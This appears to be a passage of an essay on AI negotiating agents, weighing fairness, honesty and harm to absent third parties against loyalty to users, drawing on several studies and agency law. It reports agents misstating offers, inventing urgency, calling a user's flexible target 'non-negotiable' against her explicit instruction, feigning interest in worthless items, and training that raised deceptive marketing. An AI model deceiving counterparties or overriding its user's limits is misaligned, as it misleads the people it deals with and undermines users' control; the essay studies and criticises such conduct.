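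The other five models never overpaid, and current ones would probably avoid such an obvious mistake. A less obvious version of the problem was more widespread. Agents with money to spare tended to accept the first price they could afford, so the average discount across all models was almost nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest.

In the overpayment cases, the seller's agent asked a question and used the answer to charge more than the list price. A human salesperson might do the same, and many people would think it underhanded. But a test that only checked for lies would miss it, because the agent didn't have to say anything false.

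### Honesty towards the counterparty

Pan and colleagues checked their simulated negotiations for false and misleading statements. Their test, PRESENT, used seven games and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

A user's involvement raised that side's payout by 13.7%, and much of that gain probably came from the counterparty. The largest increases were 35.8% in a game about the price of a single good and 25.9% in a game about dividing $100. In both games, once there is a deal, every extra dollar for one side is a dollar less for the other. Two other games let both players gain by trading things they valued differently, such as firewood and water for a camping trip, and there the user's involvement made no significant difference. Having a user involved seems to have made agents harder bargainers, but not better at finding deals that suited both sides. These agents made more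 offers (5.0 on average, compared with 2.9) and usually conceded less each time.

The share of agents that misbehaved towards the counterparty rose from 2.6% without a user to 5.5% with one. The researchers counted three kinds of behaviour:

- **Misunderstanding** means giving the counterparty a false account of the negotiation so far. One agent said that the other side had raised its offer by $1,000, when it had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. This rose from 1.7% to 3.6%.
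- **Unsupported urgency** means pressing the counterparty with a reason to hurry that doesn't exist. One agent warned that both sides would end up with nothing unless they closed the gap quickly, although its private reasoning noted that 30 of the 40 turns remained. This rose from 0.2% to 0.9%.
- **Out-of-scope terms** are promises that the game doesn't allow, such as follow-on work in return for a lower hourly rate. This rose from 0.7% to 1.1%, which could be chance.

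The first category is aptly named, because many of these statements may have been mistakes. Mistakes and lies both mislead the counterparty, but an agent that loses track of the offers needs a different fix from one that lies about them.

The 5.5% figure excludes cases in which an agent presents its user's flexible preference as a fixed limit, which the researchers regard as a legitimate negotiating tactic. Use of this tactic rose much more sharply, from 2.9% of negotiations to 17.4%. In one case, a user described her target as flexible and told the agent not to "invent a stricter walk-away line", but the agent told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable". Human negotiators often bluff like this, but the statement was false and the user had forbidden it. If such bluffs count as dishonest, these agents have a considerably bigger problem than the 5.5% figure suggests.

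Even a passive user, who sent only stock replies, made misconduct more common, though not as common as a fully involved one did.

| User | Change in payout | Agents that misbehaved towards the counterparty |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.6% |
| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 3.7% |
| Proper briefing, then passive | +7.0% | 4.1% |
| Fully involved | +13.7% | 5.5% |

Overall, there was almost no correlation between an agent's misconduct and its payout, so misconduct doesn't appear to win better deals. A company that judged its agents only by their prices would therefore have no reason to suspect it. Misconduct could still be harmful, because when it is this rare, a few counterparties can lose a lot without much effect on the average.

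Nobody yet knows why a user's presence has this effect. Longer negotiations explain about a third of the increase. How agents learned the user's preferences can't be the main cause. When Pan and colleagues gave agents both a user and written preferences in a follow-up with four of the models, the misconduct rate was still 7.8%, compared with 1.1% without a user.

Letting the user read the messages between the agents didn't help the counterparty either. The rate was 7.6% when the user could read them, compared with 5.5% when the user couldn't. These users were language models that no one had asked to look after the other side, so a conscientious person might do better.

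The rates also varied greatly between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 3.4% without a user to 12.9% with one, while GPT-5.6 Terra went from 1.4% to 0.4%. Both sides always used the same model, so the experiment can't show whether a strong agent is more likely to mislead a weak one.

All of these rates depend on the judgement of another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. To check it, one of the researchers labelled 20 negotiations by hand. Sol's F1 score on these was 0.84, where 1 means finding every real case with no false alarms. The next best of the four models they tried scored 0.58.

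That score is good, but the check was small, and false alarms matter a lot when the behaviour is rare. If Sol wrongly flagged two in every hundred honest agents, most of the 2.6% rate without a user would be false alarms. Those errors would not explain the increase when a user is present, because they would occur at the same rate in both conditions, unless Sol made more of them in the longer transcripts that a user's presence produces. The finding that misconduct rises is therefore more reliable than the rates.

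### Whether unequal deals are unfair

If the owner of the folding bike would have taken $30 for it, she gained $8 when Haiku sold it for $38. Her agent could have refused the deal, and the buyer's agent didn't need to lie. People have always differed in how well they bargain, and we don't normally say that a good haggler has wronged everyone who sells to him.

A weak agent can also be better than none. Someone who hates haggling and always pays the list price may gain more from a mediocre agent than an experienced negotiator gains from an excellent one. Of the employees Anthropic asked, 46% said they would pay for a service like the one they had tried. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that stronger agents may dominate weaker ones, but argues that agents could greatly reduce other inequalities, above all the power of online platforms over their users.

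The user who used to get $50 from a smaller deal and now gets $48 from a larger one has lost $2 because the other side upgraded its agent. But nobody has a right to a weak opponent, so if her $48 is unfair, it must be for some reason other than that she used to get more.

The bike owner's best ground for complaint is that she didn't know another agent would have got her $65. The argument from consent requires each side to understand what it is agreeing to, and she did know the price. Her ignorance affects her decision to rely on the agent more than the sale itself, so her complaint is mainly against whoever supplied the agent and let her think it was as good as any other. The buyer has done nothing wrong if he didn't know either.

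It would be different if the buyer's software could recognise weak agents and made them lower offers. The buyer would then be knowingly profiting from the seller's ignorance of her agent's weakness. If she knew that agents differ and chose a cheap one to save money, it is reasonable to reply that she could have hired a better one. That reply is much weaker if nobody told her that agents differ, or if she couldn't afford a better one.

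People also hire lawyers and estate agents without knowing exactly how good they are, but a bad estate agent has a limited number of clients, while one weak model may bargain for millions of people and lose a few dollars for each of them every time. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue that agents differ from earlier technologies that some people had and others lacked, because an agent pursues its user's goals by itself and competes directly with other people's agents. A better agent for one user can therefore mean a worse deal for another. They distinguish between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many, and they think agents could either widen or narrow existing divides.

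If better agents cost more, richer people will buy for a little less and sell for a little more in every transaction. Each deal may be acceptable on its own, but the pattern can still be unfair, because people lose money for having started with less, and no single counterparty is responsible.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions two remedies that others have proposed and warns that neither will be easy. One is a baseline service that would give everyone access to a reasonably good agent. Liang and Xu's results suggest that the provider would have to test how the agent bargains in each role and set its patience well, since a capable model can still be a poor seller.

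The other is a system of credentials that would let agents deal only with agents of similar capability. This would protect the gardener from a homeowner's much better agent, but it would also cut him off from every customer who had one, and he might prefer a slightly worse price to no job. Two weak agents also tend to waste more of the joint surplus, so some users would get an equal share of a smaller gain.

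A cheaper remedy would be to show users, before they approve a deal, what similar goods have sold for. The bike's owner could then refuse $38, if she and not her agent made the final decision. The employees in Project Deal saw the prices from other runs and still rated the deals as equally fair, but they saw those prices only after trading had finished, when they could no longer refuse.

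## Fairness norms built into agents

Better price information would help the bike's owner protect herself. Another approach is to make the other side's agent give some weight to how she fares. It is hard to tell whether such a norm changes the deals an agent makes or only the way it talks.

### How a norm gets into an agent

Language models first learn to predict human-written text, which is full of people sharing things and complaining about greed. A model may pick up a habit of equal division from this alone, or it may just repeat a familiar answer. We can distinguish these possibilities by changing the game so that the familiar answer no longer fits. Suppose the dictator, the player who decides how to split the money, has $100, and every dollar she gives away becomes four dollars for the recipient. A model that equalizes the results would give $20, leaving both players with $80, while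 one that maximizes the total would give all $100. A model that still gives $50 is probably repeating the familiar answer.

Training on preferences comes next. People or another model compare two answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, liken this to learning from precedents, because the model sees cases paired with judgements and then matches new cases to them. But someone who rates a negotiation will notice rudeness sooner than a bad price. A good test is therefore to compare only the payoffs from before and after the training. If they are the same, the training has only made the model more polite.

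A developer can also train a model on written principles. In a method called Constitutional AI, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written document and revises it. The developer trains the model on the revised answers, then trains it further using its own judgements, based on the same document. Developers' documents include rules on people who are not users, but a model that can recite such a rule may still ignore it in a negotiation. Cases where following the rule costs the user money can show whether the model follows it. If the developer changes that rule and retrains the model, its deals should change in those cases and stay the same elsewhere.

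In fine-tuning for bargaining, the agent negotiates thousands of times, and the developer reinforces whatever earned a high score. The fairness norm the agent learns therefore depends on whose gains the score includes. To measure the effect, we would compare the agent's concessions and false statements before and after training, using the same opponents both times.

Finally, the user can tell the agent to be fair. This method takes the least effort and is the easiest to test, since an experimenter can run the same negotiation with and without the instruction.

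### Generosity inside a model

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for generosity in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old open model from Meta, as well as in its answers. In the dictator game, the model gave away 46.4% of the money on average, while people give about 28%. It gave 49.1% when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1% when the prompt described it as selfish. Its usual generosity was therefore not very robust, since a single word in the prompt more than halved it.

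The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into "features", which often correspond to recognisable ideas. They picked the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts, about 0.02% of the total. They then kept the generous prompt but set some of these features to the values they had under the selfish prompt. Changing the features most associated with step-by-step reasoning cut giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing those associated with quick, intuitive judgements cut it by 1.0 points, and changing a random selection of the remaining features cut it by 0.6.

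They also combined the features into a single adjustment that they could turn up or down without mentioning generosity or selfishness. This changed the model's behavior in other games too. In the trust game, an investor sends money to another player, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to return. The model normally invested 16.4% of its money, but it invested 43.2% with the adjustment turned up and 2.8% with it turned down. The adjustment barely changed its answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't simply raising every number the model produced.

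Changing the features changed the amounts while the prompt stayed the same, which is better evidence of a norm that governs behaviour than any statement by the model. But "altruism" may be the wrong name for that norm. When the model was the responder in the ultimatum game, increasing the adjustment raised the smallest offer it would accept. A preference for equal division explains this better than altruism does, since refusing a low offer also costs the proposer money, which would give an altruist less reason to refuse.

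Like the neighbour, the recipient in the dictator game can't refuse. But the prompt mentions the recipient, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would take into account a neighbour whom the prompt left out. The experiment also shows that anyone who runs an open model could make it less generous as well as more, and a company that sells hard bargaining would have a motive to make it less generous.

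### Ethical texts in a negotiation

In Chaki, Gourru and Velcin's *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), two agents debated how a hospital should divide scarce resources among eight patients, who took no part in the negotiation. In one example, the resources were three intensive care beds, two ventilators, limited drugs and nursing hours, and three surgical slots a week. Over three rounds, each agent proposed a full allocation in numbers and gave reasons for it.

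One agent could look up passages from texts on an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or the philosopher John Rawls's view that the worst-off come first. The other either had no such guidance or had prompts or documents with instructions to put patients' age, race, wealth or similar traits ahead of medical need. Both ran on Llama 3.3 or Qwen 2.5, which are well behind current models.

The experiment needed cases where the theories disagree, to show which one an agent was following. Suppose two patients need the only available bed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bed would raise the first patient's prospects from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second patient's from 0.1 to 0.3. A utilitarian would give it to the first patient, who gains more, while a follower of Rawls would give it to the second, who is worse off. An agent that quotes Rawls but gives the bed to the first patient is using his language without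 applying his theory.

Agents given an ethical text proposed different allocations, so the text affected more than their language. But they didn't consistently produce the allocation that scored best under their own theory, and they remained biased towards some theories whatever they had read.

They also made biased opponents somewhat fairer. Agents with an ethical text won back resources for patients whom the biased agent had neglected, though they didn't fully persuade it. Some final allocations met fairness standards that neither agent would have met alone. This may not require much persuasion, because a compromise between an agent that favours the young and one that favours the old will look more balanced than either proposal.

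Chaki and colleagues connect the remaining unfairness to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. This seems to excuse too much, because the theorem is about methods that must work for any set of rankings. Two agents might still find a fair way to share three beds among eight particular patients. The theorem also can't explain why an agent departs from the one theory it was given.

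The patients, like the neighbour, are absent third parties, so the study is more relevant to the neighbour's case than most. However, neither agent had a user who stood to gain from an unfair allocation, whereas the shop would have to give up $10 a week to let the neighbour sleep.

### Agents that pay to punish unfairness

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether participants would give up points to punish unfair divisions. One player divided 30 points between himself and another player. An observer with 10 points saw the division and could reduce the first player's earnings to zero by giving up between 0 and 9 of her own points, depending on the round. The researchers compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 simulated participants that ran on four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

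The models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models behaved more as if they had a simple rule, rarely punishing a 15–15 split, but their punishment rate jumped at 16–14 and stayed about the same up to 20–10. Cost usually affected the models less than it affected people, although the two reasoning models, o3-mini and R1, came closer to human behaviour.

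An agent with this rule could cost its user money. If the seller of the used car asked for $13,100 when an equal split would be $13,000, a buyer's agent that punished every departure from equality would walk away over the $100 difference, and its user would lose a $900 gain. But the models in this experiment were giving up their own imaginary points, so we can't tell whether they would give up a user's money as readily.

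These models gave up points to punish someone who had treated another person badly. That looks better for outsiders than the Tilburg result, where experienced responders never refused a proposal purely for the passive player's sake. But the punishment didn't help the victim, who got the same points either way. An observer who cares about outsiders would punish here, and so would one who likes to see greedy people lose. The two would act differently if they could spend points either to punish the greedy player or to compensate the victim.

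In some versions of the experiment, participants rated how they felt before deciding whether to punish, and this made them more likely to do so. The effect was larger for three of the four models than for people. So having a model state a reaction can change what it does next, even if the statement doesn't describe anything like a feeling. A company could make its agent stricter or more lenient by changing which questions the agent answers before each decision.

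### Project Swap and the effect of instructions

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) used real books, unlike the experiments described so far, which used artificial points or fictional patients. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. An agent then represented each employee on an open trading floor, where it pitched the book, haggled and made deals with the other agents. The aim was for everyone to go home with something they would enjoy.

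Each participant also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check how well the agent could predict its user's taste. After a chat of about five minutes, the agent put 61% of pairs in the same order as the user, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they had too little information about the people they represented.

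Misjudging preferences matters for any norm that asks an agent to make sacrifices. Suppose Ana's agent can get her favourite book from Ben, which would leave Chloe with the book she brought. If Ana takes her second choice instead, all three can swap. A cooperative agent would choose the three-way swap, and Ana might well approve. But an agent that often misjudges which book Ana prefers can't accurately estimate how much Ana would give up, and it has even less information about how much Chloe would gain.

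Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. The choice of model affected negotiation results more than the instructions did. Anthropic had found the same in Project Deal, where aggressive instructions made little difference.

A larger experiment seems to suggest the opposite. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for negotiating agents, which then took part in about 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents, which were friendly and asked questions, did better on all the main measures, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves.

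These findings are compatible. The competitors could change only their agents' instructions, so differences in the results had to come largely from those instructions, and the competition couldn't show whether a better model would have mattered more. Anthropic varied both the model and the instructions, so which mattered more depends on how much it changed each. Switching from a weak model to a strong one is a much bigger change than adding "drive a hard bargain" to a prompt. Liang and Xu's agents were much more sensitive to their instructions, but those instructions included the cost of delay, a number used directly to calculate a good offer.

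The competition also doesn't prove that warmth wins deals. People who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways, for example by telling the agent to find out what the other side needed. A warm agent isn't necessarily fair, either. It may get more for its user because the other side enjoys the conversation, much as Pactum's suppliers found their negotiations easy.

Users who want their agents to treat people decently would do better to ask for specific terms. "Be fair to the seller" leaves the agent to decide what fairness is, and it may respond by becoming more polite. Anyone can check "Don't offer less than $50 for the bike" against the final price. An instruction such as "don't agree to deliveries before six in the morning" would protect the neighbour and be just as easy to check.

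### Training an agent to win

If instructions have a limited effect on an agent, training might have a larger one. The classic example is *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis et al., 2017). Lewis and colleagues had pairs of people divide books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each of them, and trained a small language model to imitate the conversations. They then had the model negotiate against a copy of itself and rewarded it for the value of the items it got.

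The rewards led the trained agents to hold out longer before agreeing. They also led some agents to pretend to want an item that was worthless to them, so that they could later "give it up" in return for something they valued. Training reinforced this tactic because it earned points, although nobody had programmed it.

That model was tiny by today's standards, but El and Zou found a similar pattern with modern language models in *Moloch's Bargain* in 2025. They trained models to write sales pitches that simulated customers would choose over a rival's. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Writing a pitch isn't bargaining, and the customers were other language models, so the percentages may not carry over to negotiations. The increase in deception is still worrying, because a company that trains its agents on the deals they close would be doing much the same thing.

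Whether training makes a negotiating agent less honest probably depends on whether dishonesty raises its reward. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, misconduct had almost no correlation with payout, so rewarding payout would do little to encourage the kinds of misconduct they counted. The trick in Lewis and colleagues' study did improve the agent's score. A developer can't know in advance which tricks an agent will discover, and so needs to check its statements separately instead of inferring honesty from the score.

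The same method could make an agent fairer if the reward counted other people. Suppose the reward for the shop's agent is the shop's gain plus a fraction w of the neighbour's gain or loss. Deal A gives a reward of 50 and deal B gives 60 − 50w, so the agent prefers A if the neighbour's losses count more than a fifth as much as the shop's gains (w > 0.2). Unlike the Fehr–Schmidt formula, this reward gives the same answer if five neighbours lose $10 each, because it adds up the harm instead of measuring inequality.

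But the developer has to supply the neighbour's loss during training, and somebody has to estimate it when the agent makes real deals. An agent trained to count her loss is also harder to sell, because the shop is the one paying for it and would earn another $10 a week using a rival product with w set to zero.

### Estimating what absent people would agree to

Contractualism is the view that an action is right if it follows principles that everyone concerned could agree to under fair conditions. Ideally, an AI system would bring everyone affected by a decision together to negotiate, but that is usually far too slow. Levine and colleagues propose that the system should instead approximate the agreement those people would reach, with more effort when the decision matters more. They call this resource-rational contractualism.

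For the night deliveries, the agent would start by listing the people affected, including the woman next door. It could then choose between several methods:

- It could ask the people involved and let them bargain, which is the most accurate method and the most expensive.
- It could simulate the bargain by modelling what each person wants and what each would get without an agreement.
- It could imagine that everybody followed the same rule. One lorry at three in the morning may be tolerable, while a lorry for every shop in the street isn't.
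- It could apply weights that an earlier agreement gave to each person's welfare, much like the w in the shop's reward.
- It could follow a ready-made rule, such as no deliveries before six.

To choose between methods, Levine and colleagues suggest maximising the expected value of

(Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N) − C

where each Δu is one affected person's gain over a "non-cooperative baseline", N is the number of people affected, and C is the cost of the method, including computing time and the trouble of asking people. The first part is the Nash product, extended to everyone affected.

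The formula's most useful feature is that it puts a value on information. Suppose the agent has no information about whether the neighbour has thick windows, and estimates that Deal B is equally likely to cost her $10 or $50. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can use the total for all three people instead of the product. Deal A gives $100, while Deal B gives either $110 or $70, an average of $90, so an agent that doesn't ask does better with A. An agent that asks first can choose B when she would lose $10 and A when she would lose $50, for an average of $105. Asking is therefore worth up to $5 a week, or $260 over a year, which is more than it would cost to ask her.

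The baseline causes more trouble. For a buyer and a seller, it is simply the fallback payoff. The neighbour can't walk away from noise, so what happens to her if the simulated talks fail depends on what the firms are allowed to do. With the original $50 loss, and with payments allowed between all three, the Nash solution gives very different results:

| If the simulated talks fail | Buyer | Seller | Neighbour |
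|---|---|---|---|
| There is no delivery contract | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Deliveries come by day | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Deliveries come at night | $70 | $70 | −$40 |

The lorries come by day in all three cases, because that produces the largest total payoff. In the first case, the neighbour can block every contract, so the firms have to give her a third of their profit, even though day deliveries don't disturb her. In the second, she can block only night deliveries, and she breaks even. In the third, she can't block anything, so she pays each firm $20 a week to deliver by day.

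The simulation can't settle whether the neighbour should have the power to refuse, because the designer has to decide that before running it. If the designer gives her a veto, the agent will protect her. If the designer copies the real world, where the firms can do as they like, the agent may conclude that a fair bargain would have her pay them. Levine and colleagues require a contract to be free of coercion, which might rule out that bargain, but the designer still has to decide whether making noise at night counts as coercion.

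Even with a sensible baseline, an agent's estimate of what someone would consent to protects them less than the power to refuse. Claude interviewed the participants in Project Swap and still ranked 39% of their book pairs in the wrong order, and nobody has interviewed the neighbour. If she works nights and sleeps during the day, an agent that chose daytime deliveries out of consideration for her would wake her up. With a real veto, she could correct the mistake without having to convince anyone.

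The estimates may also be unstable. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) cites research by Tennant and colleagues in which four frontier models changed a moral judgement in 0% to 22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. An agent should give the neighbour's sleep the same weight whether the prompt mentions her before or after the fuel savings.

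If the shop's own agent runs the simulation, it has the same reason to set her loss low that a veto agent provided by the firms would have. Levine and colleagues say that real negotiation still matters, most of all in new situations that involve several parties and need a definite agreement.

Simulated bargaining is still much better than ignoring the resident, which is the realistic alternative in many cases because nobody is going to consult every resident about every parcel. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent go ahead when the harm is small by any plausible estimate, and to have it ask the resident, or someone who answers to her, when the estimate could change the decision. Asking only helps if the firms must accept a refusal.

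### Whether fair agents get exploited

Many people would object that an unfair agent can take advantage of a fair one. Suppose the buyer's agent is built to seek equal splits and opens with $13,000 for the used car. The seller's agent asks for $13,800, and they settle halfway, at $13,400. The buyer gets $600 of the $2,000 surplus instead of $1,000 because his agent opened at the equal split and then made a concession. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents that claimed more in their opening offers tended to earn more.

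The trust game also gives the objection some support. With the generosity adjustment turned up, Zhang, Wang and colleagues' model sent 43.2% of its money to another player, who was free to keep it. A user would have good reason to avoid an agent that behaved this way with strangers.

The usual way to keep a fair agent from being exploited is to make its fairness conditional. The agent offers a fair deal to anyone who will accept one, but doesn't let the other side profit from demanding more. Refusing every unequal offer would achieve this, but many good deals would fail because honest people disagree about what is fair. In 2013 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a gentler version in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. The agent accepts some loss from an unfair demand, but makes sure that the other side also does worse than it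 would have done by being fair.

A negotiating agent could do this by refusing some demands at random, and refusing larger demands more often. The probabilities below are invented, but any others that make the seller's average gain fall would also work.

| Seller's final price | Chance that the agent accepts | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13,000 | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
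| $13,200 | 80% | $960 | $640 |
| $13,500 | 60% | $900 | $300 |
| $13,800 | 45% | $810 | $90 |

A seller who knows this rule does best by asking for $13,000. If she sincerely thinks $13,100 is fair, perhaps because she has just replaced the tyres, the agent might accept 90% of the time, and her average gain would be $990.

The rule makes the agent refuse some offers that the buyer would like to take. Once he has received an offer of $13,500, for example, he is better off accepting it than risking losing the car. If he can overrule the agent, the seller may ask to speak to him instead. The benefit comes later, as sellers learn that the agent won't give in, and it goes mostly to other people. The rule therefore suits a product with a million users better than a person who sells one car every ten years. The benefit also depends on the other side understanding the rule, but Ali's proposer kept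 making offers that one group was certain to refuse.

The agent also needs an accurate estimate of the fair price. If it wrongly estimates that a dealer would pay the seller only $11,500, when he would pay $12,000, it will set the fair price at $12,750, and a seller who asks for $13,000 will seem greedy. By its estimate, it would have to refuse at least one in six such offers to keep her from gaining by asking for more than $12,750.

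Lying is a bigger problem. If the seller claims that a dealer has offered her $13,000, an agent that believes her will calculate a fair price of $13,500 and accept it every time. When an agent splits the gains equally based on what people say about their alternatives, each dollar the seller adds to a false offer raises the price by 50 cents. Asking to see the dealer's written offer would help more than any change to how the agent defines fairness.

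A fairness norm has to be unconditional to protect the neighbour, however. A conditionally fair agent rewards people who treat its user well and makes things worse for those who treat the user badly, and she does neither. An agent that is considerate only towards people who could retaliate would treat her as the proposers in Tilburg treated the passive player.

Giving weight to outsiders' interests may also make an agent easier to exploit, because a counterparty can invent outsiders. A haulier's agent might claim that the shop should pay more for day deliveries because they would put two drivers out of work. An agent that ignored all such claims would avoid this trick but would also fail to protect real outsiders. An agent could instead give weight to harms it can check, such as those to people whose houses appear on a map beside the loading bay, and ask for evidence of the rest.

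If the shop's agent avoids disturbing the neighbour and a competitor's agent doesn't, the shop is $10 a week worse off. That loss is unlikely to ruin the shop, but over thousands of contracts such losses would give firms a reason to choose a less considerate agent. Random refusals won't solve this, since the competitor isn't part of the negotiation. A ban on night deliveries would, because it would bind both shops, so neither agent would have to choose between the neighbour's sleep and its user's profits.

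## What an agent owes its user and what it owes others

Without a ban on night deliveries, the shop's agent has to choose between $10 a week for its user and a night's sleep for the woman next door. Many people would say the choice isn't the agent's to make. The owner wants it to get a good contract, and a negotiator that looks after everybody else isn't doing that job.

### The case for a partisan agent

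The argument for this view has three premises:

1. The user authorised the agent to pursue the user's interests.
2. The counterparty has an agent of its own and can refuse any deal.
3. The law protects people outside the negotiation.

The agent should bargain only for its user, on the idea that the two sides' agents divide the labour. The buyer's agent doesn't need to ask whether $12,100 is enough for the used car, because the seller's agent will do that and has much better information about the seller. If both agents tried to be fair to both sides, a seller who exaggerated her needs would have both agents bargaining in her favour.

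Premise 1 is mostly sound. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. But users can authorise only what they may do themselves, since, as Riedl and Desai put it, the principal's authority never supersedes the law. If unloading at three in the morning is illegal, the shop's owner can't make it legal by delegating it to software.

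Even if a deal is legal, the owner may not want it. Under the Restatement of Agency, an agent has authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wishes. An owner who asked for cheap deliveries may never have thought about what time they would arrive, and may know the neighbor they could disturb.

Premise 2 is true of an internet provider with a department for customers who threaten to leave. It is weaker for the gardener with a cheap agent, who can refuse a bad offer but may not recognise one. In Liu's test of negotiating agents, the model that revealed its user's limit most often did so in 80% of negotiations, and the model that revealed it least often did so in 2%. A user whose agent reveals her limit can still refuse a deal, but refusing protects only what she would have without one.

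The agent may not act in its user's interest. Riedl and Desai imagine one that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys it at the higher price because the agent's maker has an arrangement with the seller. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, warn that companies that profit from personal data could promote consumer agents that accept lenient privacy terms, and that app stores could rank stricter agents lower.

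None of this obliges the homeowner's agent to pay the gardener more than he asks. But the division of labour between the two sides justifies hard bargaining only if the other side is competently represented. If the gardener's agent misreads a figure and offers a week's work for the price of a day's, the homeowner's agent can't assume that the gardener's interests have been protected.

For the neighbour, premise 2 is simply false. She has no agent and can't refuse, so the whole argument rests on premise 3.

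The law gives her some protection. According to Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law*, agency law ensures that people who act through agents don't escape liability for their choices, so the shop can't blame its software. But this only preserves whatever liability the shop would have had without the software. If the town has no rule about night deliveries, she may have no claim. Even if it has one, a lawsuit could easily cost her as much as the $2,600 she loses each year, and if the same loss were spread across 50 households at a dollar a week each, probably none would sue. Kolt (2026) also doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret.

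Where a law is practical, it is a better remedy than changing the agents, so a partisan can argue that we should improve the noise laws instead. But legislators can't foresee every harmful contract, and agents are already signing contracts.

### The case for counting everyone

The opposite view is that an agent should give equal weight to everyone its deals affect. The best argument for it concerns the developer more than the individual agent. Unlike a lawyer with one client, a company whose model bargains for ten million people uses the same training for the agents of shops, suppliers and people who live next to shops.

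If a thousand pairs of firms use this model and all choose deal B over deal A, the firms gain an extra $20,000 a week and the neighbours lose $50,000. If many of the neighbours use the same model, its users could be worse off as a group, even though every agent got its user the best available contract. A company that cared about all its users would have reason to build agents that choose A.

The same thing can happen without an absent third party. Pasquale and Carter describe a bank that offers each customer a small one-time discount for letting its app track what they do in other apps. An agent that considers only its own user may well accept. Once enough customers have agreed, the bank knows a great deal about all of them, and its profit from this could far exceed the discounts. Agents that took the other customers into account might hold out for a better share of that profit.

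The main difficulty is that the agent is spending somebody else's money. Deal A costs the shop $520 a year. If a bookkeeper sent $520 to the woman next door without asking, the owner would probably fire him, however badly she needed the sleep. An agent that passes up $520 hasn't taken money from the shop, but the owner asked for the best contract, didn't get it, and doesn't know. He also can't tell what else the agent is giving up on his behalf. If he suspects this, he may stop telling the agent his real limits, and it will then bargain badly even when no outsider is involved.

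A user may also switch to an agent that bargains harder. In Project Swap, Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure everyone went home with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, but the ruthless ones scored only 0.02 points higher on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*. Using Anthropic's stronger model instead of its cheapest one raised the score by 0.12 points.

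Ruthlessness brought only a small reward, which is mildly encouraging. But the participants were colleagues swapping books they no longer wanted, and the result may not hold for firms with thousands of contracts.

The Restatement suggests an answer to the problem of trust, but not to the problem of competition. An agent may do something that would otherwise be disloyal if it has disclosed the relevant facts, dealt fairly with the principal and obtained the principal's consent. An owner who knowingly chooses a considerate agent therefore can't complain of disloyalty when the agent turns down night deliveries. But the owners who care least about their neighbours are the least likely to choose such an agent.

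### Bargaining hard within limits

A middle position is that an agent should bargain for its user, deal honestly with the counterparty, and refuse deals that seriously harm outsiders. Under this view, the buyer's agent may hold out for $12,100 and keep quiet about his $14,000 limit, but it may not invent a rival seller. An agent arranging waste disposal must refuse a cheap contract if the contractor plans to empty the drums into a stream that people drink from.

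This position keeps most of the partisan argument but corrects it where people can't protect themselves by refusing a deal. It requires honesty because a counterparty that believes a false statement can't judge well whether to refuse, and it limits the harm an agent may do to people who have no power to refuse.

Training an agent to be both honest and tough may be hard. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's testing. The training of its predecessor, Opus 4.7, included exercises in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, which Anthropic found had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Opus 4.8, trained without them, was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Li and Shi treat this as an instance of a basic trade-off, but one company's experience is weak evidence for that. Different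 exercises might teach firmness without dishonesty, and misconduct had almost no correlation with payout in Pan and colleagues' simulations.

The hardest part is deciding which harms are serious. Poisoned water clearly qualifies, but broken sleep is debatable. If the threshold for serious harm is low, the agent will often give up its user's money, which brings back the problem of trust. If it is high, the agent will sign deal B.

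A strict rule would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 1% of contracts would seriously harm somebody, and an agent refuses 90% of these but also mistakenly refuses 5% of the harmless ones (invented figures). Out of 1,000 contracts, it would refuse 9 harmful ones and about 50 harmless ones, which most firms would not tolerate for long.

Unless the harm would be grave, it is better for the agent to ask its user. The shop's agent could tell the owner that night deliveries would save him $10 a week but would probably wake the people next door. If that turned out to be a false alarm, he would have lost a minute rather than the contract. He might happily choose day deliveries, and giving up the $520 would then be his own decision. Asking is less practical for companies that want negotiations with no human involvement, but they could answer such questions when they set up the agent.

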